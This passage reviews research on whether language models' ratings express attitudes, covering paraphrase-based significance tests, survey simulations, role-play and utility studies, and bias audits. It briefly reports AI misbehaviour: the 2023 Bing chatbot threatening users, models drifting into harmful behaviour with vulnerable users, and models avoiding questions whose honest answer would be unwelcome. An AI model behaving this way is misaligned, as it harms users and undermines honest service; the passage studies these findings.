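Helm and Priebe proposed a test that takes wording into account in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (May 2026). Their example is market research with simulated shoppers. A model plays each shopper, reads a sentence from a customer who wants to buy sneakers or boots, and answers whether it would be interested in the same product. Each sentence has many paraphrases, such as "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers".

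A standard method, the sign test, counts how many shoppers prefer sneakers to boots and compares the count with tosses of a fair coin. This treats 50 shoppers as 50 independent tosses, but the same model plays all of them and reads the same sentences each time. If it responds well to the word "trainers", many of the shoppers will shift together. Helm and Priebe describe this with

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ij}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_i) + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

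where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that shopper $i$ says yes to paraphrase $j$, $p_i$ is the shopper's usual probability, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The term $u_j$ is the paraphrase's effect on all the shoppers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is its extra effect on one of them. As printed, the paper's equations use the same $u_j$ for sneakers and boots, which would make it cancel in the comparison. The problem arises because each product has its own paraphrases, with their own effects.

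Helm and Priebe measured false alarms by splitting the sneaker paraphrases into two groups and comparing the groups. A sound test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, the sign test found a difference in 31% to 72% of samples for the nine models that did not always say yes, while Helm and Priebe's own test found one in 2% to 8%.

The new test treats the wordings as the sample instead of the shoppers. To apply it to "art", one would write several paraphrases of the rating question and use each of them with and without the science role. For each paraphrase, the researcher subtracts the average rating without the role from the average with it. Suppose eight paraphrases give these differences:

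−0.6, −0.4, −0.7, −0.1, −0.5, +0.1, −0.3, −0.5

The eight differences average −0.375. If the role had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so all $2^8 = 256$ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the eight sizes would be equally likely. Six of them give an average at least as far from zero as −0.375, so $p = 6/256 \approx 0.023$. More runs of each paraphrase would make the eight differences more precise but would not add new ones.

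The test needs at least six paraphrases to reach significance at the 5% level. With five, there are 32 patterns of signs, so even if all the differences point the same way, the p-value is $2/32 = 0.0625$. Helm and Priebe report some significant results with five, but these would have to come from drawing sign patterns at random instead of listing all 32.

This limit also affects their advice to spend a budget on paraphrases instead of repeats. With 50 shoppers, 20 paraphrases and 5 runs of each, the test detected the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model's preference between sneakers and boots every time. With 5 paraphrases and 20 runs of each, it did so 49% of the time. Part of this gap is because five paraphrases can barely produce a significant result, however clear the preference. The advice is still sound, since the formula for the standard error also supports it.

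The preferred product depended on the model. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers, while the Qwen model of the same size preferred boots. Likewise, a result for "art" from one model may not hold for another.

### When many runs are useful

Researchers still need many runs to learn how a model's answers vary. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) studied this with 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey on topics such as family, religion and politics. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered in English, German and Czech, giving either a bare number or a justification followed by a number. Libovický compared the models' most likely answers with answers drawn at random, and both with the answers of people in six countries.

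Libovický rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared difference between the model's mean answer and the human mean across all questions. On this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Mistral justified its answers, it differed from Americans by 0.022 with randomly drawn tokens and by 0.188 with the most likely ones. Depending on how its tokens were chosen, the same model looked either about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or further from Americans than any country in the study.

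Even when the model's average answers matched the survey's, its answers to different questions were related differently from people's. In a survey, people's answers about religion tend to be related to their answers about the family. Libovický correlated the answers to every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across runs for the models. The tables of correlations for any two countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The table for Mistral, in the version with the best-matching averages, was 1.62 away from the American one, and its correlations were stronger than people's.

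Libovický takes the strong correlations as a sign that models give overly simple and consistent sets of opinions. The procedure may have contributed to the correlations, because each run put the whole questionnaire into one conversation. The model could see its earlier answers, so an unusual early answer could influence many later ones. Asking each question separately would remove this influence, but it would break the link between answers from the same run.

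The comparison also treats each run as a respondent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cautions against reading variation between runs as differences between members of a population.

Libovický recommends at least 100 runs, because the measure based on averages took about that many to stabilize. Most of the earlier studies listed in the paper used ten or fewer. However, Libovický did not vary the wording or order of the questions. A hundred runs give a stable estimate for one wording, but several wordings must be tested to find out whether it holds for other wordings.

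### An experiment that could settle the case of "art"

The two original studies differed in persona, list, question and model version all at once. A new experiment should vary these separately and include every combination:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Role | None, a person taking part in a survey, an accountant, a professor of physics, a painter |
| Other words in the prompt | None, the nine other cues from the 2025 study, nine everyday words |
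| Order of the list | Ten orders, with each word once in every position |
| Question | The sentiment the word inspires, how the model perceives the word |
| Paraphrases | Eight of each question and each role |

The two questions are separate conditions because they may differ in meaning, but the paraphrases must all mean the same thing. Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before collecting data.

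The 80 combinations of role, question and paraphrase, each with two lists and ten orders, make 1,600 prompts, which the researcher could run five times each. In the condition without a list, "art" and the 18 other words each need their own prompt for each combination, which adds 1,520 prompts. These need about 20 runs each because there are no list orders to average over. The total is 38,400 calls per model. For comparison, each model in Kriegmair and Wulff's study produced about 7.5 million ratings.

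A smaller pilot would show whether this is the best use of the budget. In a test of safety ratings, Messing found that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%. Going to five prompts and eight runs reduced it by only another 5%, at more than ten times the cost.

The main comparison is how much the physics role changes the rating of "art" in the science list and outside it:

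$$\big[V(\text{physicist}, \text{list}) - V(\text{none}, \text{list})\big] - \big[V(\text{physicist}, \text{alone}) - V(\text{none}, \text{alone})\big]$$

where $V$ is the average rating of "art". The researcher can calculate this separately for each paraphrase and apply the test of signs to the eight results. The same calculation for the other words would show whether any change is specific to "art". The likeliest outcomes have different explanations:

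| Result | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The physicist role lowers "art" with and without a list, and the accountant role does not | The science role |
| All the roles lower "art" about equally | Role-play in general |
| The science list lowers "art" even without a role | The other words |
| "Art" falls only when the physicist role and the science list come together | The interaction of role and list |
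| All the words fall by about the same amount | A general prompt effect |
| The average for "art" stays the same but its label changes | The ratings of the other words |

The last two rows show why averages should be published beside labels. For every condition, the report should give the average rating of "art", the spread of that rating across paraphrases, the word's rank among the other words, and then the label. To reproduce the original labels and auras, the researcher would also have to collect associations and their ratings, preferably in separate prompts.

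Eight paraphrases would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. Suppose the effect of the physics role varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.3, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for the role's effect would then extend about 0.3 points on either side of the estimate, both in the science list and without a list. That is precise enough to tell a one-point fall from no change, but not to rule out a fall of 0.2. The comparison between the two conditions would be less precise, because it combines the uncertainty of both.

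The experiment should use current models from several developers, including at least one open-weight model so that others can repeat it on the same version. It should also include GPT-3.5 if a version from the period of the original studies is still available. Without that version, the experiment could show whether a science role lowers the rating of "art" in today's models, but the cause of the 2025 result would remain uncertain.

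## Whether a rating expresses an attitude

People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. In a Cold War survey experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure rose to 73%. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite this result and a more basic problem, which is that people's answers are unstable over time. When interviewers asked the same people the same question six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

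### Attitudes in people: stored or built on the spot

One view is that people store their attitudes and retrieve them when asked. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) defines an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an overall evaluation of it. When someone who finds cockroaches disgusting sees one, the disgust comes to mind without deliberation. These links vary in strength. A college basketball fan has firm views on dozens of teams and players, while someone with no interest in the sport may have no stored evaluation of any of them.

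Zaller and Feldman argue that people have no ready-made answer to most political questions. Instead, they have many considerations, which are reasons to favour one side or the other. A question brings a few of these to mind, especially ones they have thought about recently, and they answer by averaging them. In May, one teacher in the data wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

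Such answers can be very unstable. Suppose that 60% of a person's considerations favour a policy and 40% count against it, and that each answer depends on whichever one comes to mind. The chance of giving the same answer twice is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. For someone who answers by tossing a coin, the chance is 0.50. Interviewing each person twice would therefore hardly distinguish the one who leans towards the policy from the one who has no opinion. Distinguishing them reliably would take about 100 independent answers, which are impractical to collect from people, who remember what they said, but easy to collect from a language model.

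*Attitude Construction* (Schwarz, 2007) extends this view to attitudes in general. People form evaluations when they need them, and the evaluations are stable when similar information comes to mind each time. Context also affects the results of very fast tests, which psychologists once hoped would reveal a stored attitude by leaving no time to deliberate. In one experiment, the same Black faces drew more negative automatic responses when shown against a picture of an urban street than against one of a church.

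Schwarz also reports that strong attitudes resist persuasion better than weak ones but are no less sensitive to the wording and order of questions. So if a list of science words lowers a model's rating of "art", that alone is not evidence that its evaluation of art was weak.

Defenders of stored attitudes reply that an answer combines the attitude with the situation, so answers can vary around an average while the attitude stays the same. Schwarz attributes this reply to the psychologists Eagly and Chaiken. He accepts that it fits the data but thinks the stored attitude is unnecessary, since general principles of judgment already explain when answers will be stable. He also thinks no experiment could settle the matter.

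For a language model, the two views are easier to combine. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same between conversations, and the model computes each rating afresh from them and the prompt. This report calls an evaluation a stable attitude if it stays similar across wordings, roles and occasions that ought not to change it. Getting similar ratings from runs that all used the same prompt does not establish such an attitude. People's answers are also unstable, so unstable ratings do not rule one out.

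Asking for more thought does not necessarily bring out a truer attitude either. Zaller and Feldman expected people to answer more consistently a month later if they had to discuss the question before answering it. People who did so were no more consistent than those who did not, and the less politically aware were less consistent, though a difference between the two versions of the questionnaire may partly explain this. Psychologists have suggested that explaining an opinion brings to mind reasons that are easy to put into words, at the expense of feelings. A model that reasons before it rates "art" might likewise produce whatever is easy to write about art.

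### The rating as an artefact of the prompt

The most sceptical reading is that the rating comes from the prompt and is no evidence of how the model evaluates the word. The best support for this reading is that answers can change with irrelevant features, such as the order of the options. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral preferences, found that asking a question in several ways revealed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden.

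*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered mathematical problems consistently but gave unstable answers on the subjective task of predicting the emoji for a tweet, even with settings meant to reduce randomness. Several emojis can suit the same tweet, so a model's answers could vary whatever its values are. The result is better evidence that some questions have no single answer than that models have no values.

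The main objection to the sceptical reading is that much of a rating stays the same when the prompt changes. Paraphrases usually make little difference, and models rank words in nearly the same order as people do. A sceptic can reply that the model has simply learned what the words mean, since anyone who knows what "torture" and "holiday" mean can rank them correctly without consulting their own feelings.

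This reply is inconsistent with part of the original claim, because the model's knowledge of the words does not come from the prompt. A narrower claim about particular words is still plausible. The prompt may have little effect on the low rating of "torture" but a large effect on whether "art" gets a 3 or a 4.

### The rating as a report of how people talk

Abramski and colleagues call language models "psycho-social mirrors" and compare them to children who pick up a fear of mathematics from parents and teachers. On this reading, a low rating of "math" reflects how some group of people talks about mathematics. One argument for this reading is that models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. It would also explain why GPT-3 rated "math" as low as the high-school students did.

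But in the same study, GPT-4 rated "math" much higher than GPT-3 did on the same prompt, and society had not become much fonder of mathematics between the two models. A defender of this reading can reasonably answer that further training changes whose language the model reproduces. GPT-4 might talk about mathematics like an encouraging tutor, while GPT-3 talked about it like a bored student. However, whether a model talks like the tutor or the student would then be a fact about the trained model, so the rating would not reflect only society.

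One could test the mirror reading by asking the model to rate each word twice, once for itself and once as most adults would. If the two ratings matched even for words that divide opinion, there would be no reason to think the model had a separate view. If they differed consistently, the model would at least be distinguishing its own answer from general opinion.

The question about the model itself would need careful wording. *Value Leakage* (2026) contains three prompts for rating a model's "own" preference from 0 to 100: how much the model would like the user to do an activity, how much it would personally enjoy the activity, and how enthusiastic it would be about doing it. A model could give "going for a run" a 90 on the first and a 50 on the others without being inconsistent.

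### The rating as a character's attitude

A model that plays a physicist may give the rating it predicts the physicist would give, in which case the attitude would belong to the character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply this idea to everything a chatbot writes. The text before the user's first message describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. They argue that the model has no "true authentic voice" underneath the character.

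Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions has one object in mind throughout, but a model does not have to settle on any object. If the user asks it to reveal the answer and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. They think that characters work the same way. The conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence narrows them down.

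This suggests that the prompt "you are a professor of physics" leaves open a wide range of professors, some of whom love art. A rating of 2 on one run and 4 on the next could come from two different professors. An average over runs would describe the range and might not measure any single professor's attitude.

The main objection is that Shanahan and colleagues focus on the base model, before the further training that turns it into a product. Developers now train chat models extensively to play one character. If that training works, the character could become a lasting feature of the model, more like a personality than a role. The reply is that this training can fail to keep the model in character. Shanahan and colleagues point to the Bing chatbot of February 2023, which threatened users and declared its love for them. Bing's chatbot is an old system, but newer evidence on the stability of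 the assistant character also gives this reply some support.

They also concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" when a model can affect the world, for example by sending email. If a model helps a foundation choose which projects to fund, a dislike of art will cost artists the same amount of money whether it belongs to the model or only to its character.

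### The rating as a disposition partly hidden by noise

The most ambitious reading is that the model has its own tendency to evaluate things in a certain way, and that its answers vary around that tendency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer the best-known evidence in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

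They then described the choices with an equation in which each outcome $A$ has an average utility $m_A$ and varies randomly around it with a standard deviation $s_A$. The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If "visit a gallery" has an average of 1, "fill in a tax form" has an average of 0, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses the gallery 76% of the time. It chooses the tax form the other 24% of the time, even though its underlying preference has not changed.

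A respondent with no preferences would often make circular choices, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. If coin tosses decided all three choices, two of the eight possible results, or 25%, would be circular. Mazeika and colleagues found circular choices less than 1% of the time for the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

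Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They tested whether such preferences hold when the task changes by giving five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices between 50 outcomes in five contexts. The models either answered the question on its own or made the same choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

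The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least one pair of contexts. The researchers also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money has the same utility as saving a life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

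In a related test, Llama-3.3-70B chose between countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance. Many checks in earlier research used only paraphrases, which can make a preference look more stable than it is.

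Defenders of the disposition reading can point to the correlation of 0.96 and question whether the answers should stay the same across contexts. The video script had to be in the first person, so the model was writing words for the user to speak and may have chosen what such a user would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in preference from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects. The 2.47 figure also includes some noise, since the highest of five uncertain estimates will exceed the lowest even if context has no effect.

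The evidence therefore supports claims about broad preferences better than claims about fine ones. A model that prefers saving lives to receiving money will probably do so in most ordinary contexts. It is much less certain whether the model ranks one life-saving outcome above another. A difference between "art" and "physics", which most people regard as good, is closer to a fine preference.

### What remains when the role is removed

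Coherence also does not show whose preferences the researchers have measured. Mazeika and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and computed utilities for them as well, but these would not be considered Llama's own. A model that consistently predicts the choices of a character, or of the average internet user, will also avoid cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

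It is easy to distinguish a person's own attitudes from those of a role they play. A painter pretending to be a narrow-minded physicist may rate "art" a 2, but the painter still loves art, will say so afterward, and may refuse to continue if the game becomes insulting. When a researcher removes the physicist from a model's prompt, the model usually returns to the default assistant, the helpful character its developers trained it to play. Researchers disagree about whether this assistant is like the painter, with attitudes of its own, or is another role.

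Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles and as itself. They averaged its internal activations for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant end.

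The researchers then tracked the models' positions along this line during conversations. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant's usual position. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it and sometimes led to harmful or bizarre behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

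Some of their evidence does suggest that the assistant resembles an actor who is still present behind the role. Models given the role of a lawyer, for example, often still called themselves language models while offering legal advice. Steering models away from the assistant's end of the line made them more likely to take on a role completely.

On the other hand, the base version of Gemma, which had no assistant training, had nearly the same main directions. This could mean that training builds the assistant from human characters the model had already learned. But the base model was processing answers written by the trained version, so the comparison shows only that it could represent the differences between the roles, not that it would have played them the same way.

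These findings also suggest that the "no persona" condition is not fully neutral. The default assistant resembled a generalist or a reviewer, and in two of the three models "poet" was among the roles least like it. A model without an assigned role might therefore rate "art" somewhat as an analyst would. The study did not measure ratings of words, but this possibility is a reason to include several roles in any comparison.

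If the assistant did have views that persisted behind a role, they would probably leak into the performance, as an actor's accent sometimes does. A simple way to describe this is

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,g + \lambda\,d$$

where $g$ is the average rating of the real group, $d$ is the model's rating in its default role, and $\lambda$ is the amount of leakage, between 0 and 1. Suppose that real physicists rate "art" 4.2 and the default assistant rates it 3.4. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the simulated physicists would give it a 4.0.

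For any value of $\lambda$, the result must lie between the two ratings. Real scientists were positive about art, and GPT-3.5 without a role gave it positive associations. If both correspond to ratings above the midpoint, no mixture of them could produce a rating below it. In that case, GPT-3.5's negative result for "art" reflected neither what scientists think nor the model's default view. A caricature of scientists, an effect of the list, or the relative labelling rule could still explain the result.

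The default assistant is nevertheless the best candidate for a model's "own" attitude, if it has one. Developers shape it deliberately, most users interact with it, and it returns when a role is removed. However, the evidence that it is stable covers only certain kinds of conversation. In the experiments on Gemma's preferences between tasks, assigned personas changed the internal evaluation as well as the choices, while one would expect an actor's own opinions to stay the same during a role. It is therefore safer to write "in its default role, the model rates art highly" than "the model really likes art".

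### Whether stated evaluations predict choices

An attitude should have some effect on what its holder does, but even in people the two are only loosely related. According to Schwarz, a 1969 review found that correlations between stated attitudes and behaviour rarely exceeded 0.30. Later reviews put the figure at around 0.40 once they took the circumstances into account, so attitudes explain about 16% of the variation in behaviour. Fazio argues that the definition of an attitude should not require matching behaviour, because that would settle by definition how well attitudes predict behaviour.

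According to Schwarz, a rating predicts a choice if the person thinks about the thing in a similar way on both occasions. Someone asked in a survey how much they like Volvos considers a few features of the car, but considers many more when deciding whether to buy one. By the same reasoning, a rating of "art" in a list of sciences might predict how a model ranks school subjects for a science magazine, but not how it helps a student with a painting.

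Research on language models often contrasts stated preferences, which a model expresses in answer to a general question, with revealed preferences, which it shows by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then decide what to do at the controls of a trolley. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that these decisions are also stated preferences, because the scenarios are imaginary.

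The gap also depends on which answers a model may give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated preferences matched forced choices in scenarios much better when models could give a neutral answer to the general question. This makes sense, because a model with no preference between two values would otherwise have to pick one arbitrarily. When the scenarios also offered a neutral answer, many models chose "depends" or "equal preference" so consistently that the correlation fell to about zero or below. A low correlation may therefore mean that the model gave neutral answers in the scenarios rather than that it acted against its stated values.

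To give choices consequences, Wang and colleagues offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model begin the task it picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that, other things being equal, a model would pick such a question only about one time in seven. More capable models had stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less.

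The choice is better evidence of a disposition than a rating, because it determines what the user receives. It is less clear that the task burdens or rewards the model, as an hour of tedious work burdens a person. Several models also strongly favoured one of the two positions, a bias the researchers removed statistically.

The models almost always preferred questions designed to elicit what they had written when free to choose a topic. Researchers had used a language model to construct these questions, while the alternatives came from Quora. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so the quality of the writing may explain part of this preference.

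The models had similar preferences between types of question, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest overlapping training data as the cause. This agreement fits the mirror reading at least as well as the idea that each model has its own attitude. The two readings are compatible here, since a model can acquire a lasting disposition by learning from what people write, much as children acquire dispositions from their parents.

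None of these studies tested whether ratings of single words predict choices. For "art", a researcher could have a model choose between two tasks, one about art and one not, and complete the one it chose. The tasks could be explaining how fresco painting works and explaining how a telescope works, with prompts matched for length, difficulty and quality of writing. Using the same role and context for the ratings and the choices would keep differences in framing from hiding a link between them. The researcher should also compare the quality of the explanations, because a model could do worse work on some tasks even when it can't choose between them.

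### What each kind of evidence allows a researcher to claim

Claims about a model's view of art range from a description of some output to a statement about the model's attitudes. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Under this prompt, the model rated art low" | The average rating over repeated runs of the prompt |
| "The scientist role lowers the model's rating of art" | The same prompts with and without the role, in several paraphrases |
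| "In its default role, the model rates art low" | Low ratings without an assigned role, across wordings, lists and ordinary tasks |
| "The model tends to favour other subjects over art" | Choices or differences in the quality of its work, in tasks that are otherwise alike |
| "The model has a stable negative attitude to art" | Ratings and choices that agree, and that persist across contexts and roles that ought not to change them |
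| "The model dislikes art" | All of the above, and a reason to think that the model has feelings about art |

The 2025 study of "art" does not quite support even the first claim, because it published a relative label and no average rating.

A stable attitude can produce different ratings under different prompts, so the evidence should include some prompts that ought to change the rating, such as one asking the model to play a character who hates art. If the rating of art did not fall under that prompt, the model might be giving everything a 4.

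"Dislikes" is hard to justify because in ordinary speech it implies a feeling. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose, which lets them study choices without deciding whether models are conscious. A writer who uses "dislikes" in that limited sense should say so, since most readers will take it to mean more.

### Bias audits

An audit of bias often does not need to establish whether a model has an attitude. If a tutoring program puts students off mathematics, the harm is the same whether the cause is the prompt, the training data, a character or a disposition. The auditor should test the program with its real instructions and the kinds of questions students ask. A rating from 1 to 5, which students never see, is at best an indirect sign of what the program will write to them.

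How an auditor interprets the rating matters more when they want to generalise from one setting to another or fix the problem. Changing the instructions may be enough if a phrase in them is the cause, but the developer may have to retrain the model if the cause is a disposition that appears in many contexts.

One team made 20.3 million comparisons between places with GPT-4o-mini and concluded that the model systematically favoured the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues later ran a smaller version on their five models. With the bare question, every model leaned further towards the North than its average across contexts, and with the video script every model leaned further towards the South. On subjective questions, three of the five favoured the South overall. An audit that used only the bare question would have overstated the models' usual preference for the North.

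A default prompt can also fail to reveal a troubling preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none when it was given only the question. An auditor who reports that a model has no such preference should therefore name the contexts tested.

### Simulated survey respondents

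A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs it to reproduce other people's attitudes accurately, without adding its own. If one view of art appeared in every role, that would be good evidence of a stable attitude, but it would make the simulation worse because the answers of simulated painters and accountants would all partly reflect the assistant's view.

The right test is to compare a model's answers with those of real members of the group, and the average answer is only part of that comparison. In Libovický's World Values Survey experiment, when the models justified their answers, Mistral matched the average American answers better than Llama 3 did, but its answers to different questions were too strongly related. The overall strength of these relations was 2.80 for Mistral, 1.70 for Llama and about 1.66 for people. Mistral would be better for estimating the average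 answer to a question. Llama would be somewhat better for studying how strongly opinions go together, although Llama's pattern of correlations was still further from the American one than any two countries' patterns were from each other.

By this standard, the negative label that the simulated scientists gave "art" counts as an error in the simulation. To conclude that GPT-3.5 itself perceives art negatively, one would have to show that the rating did not come from its assigned role.
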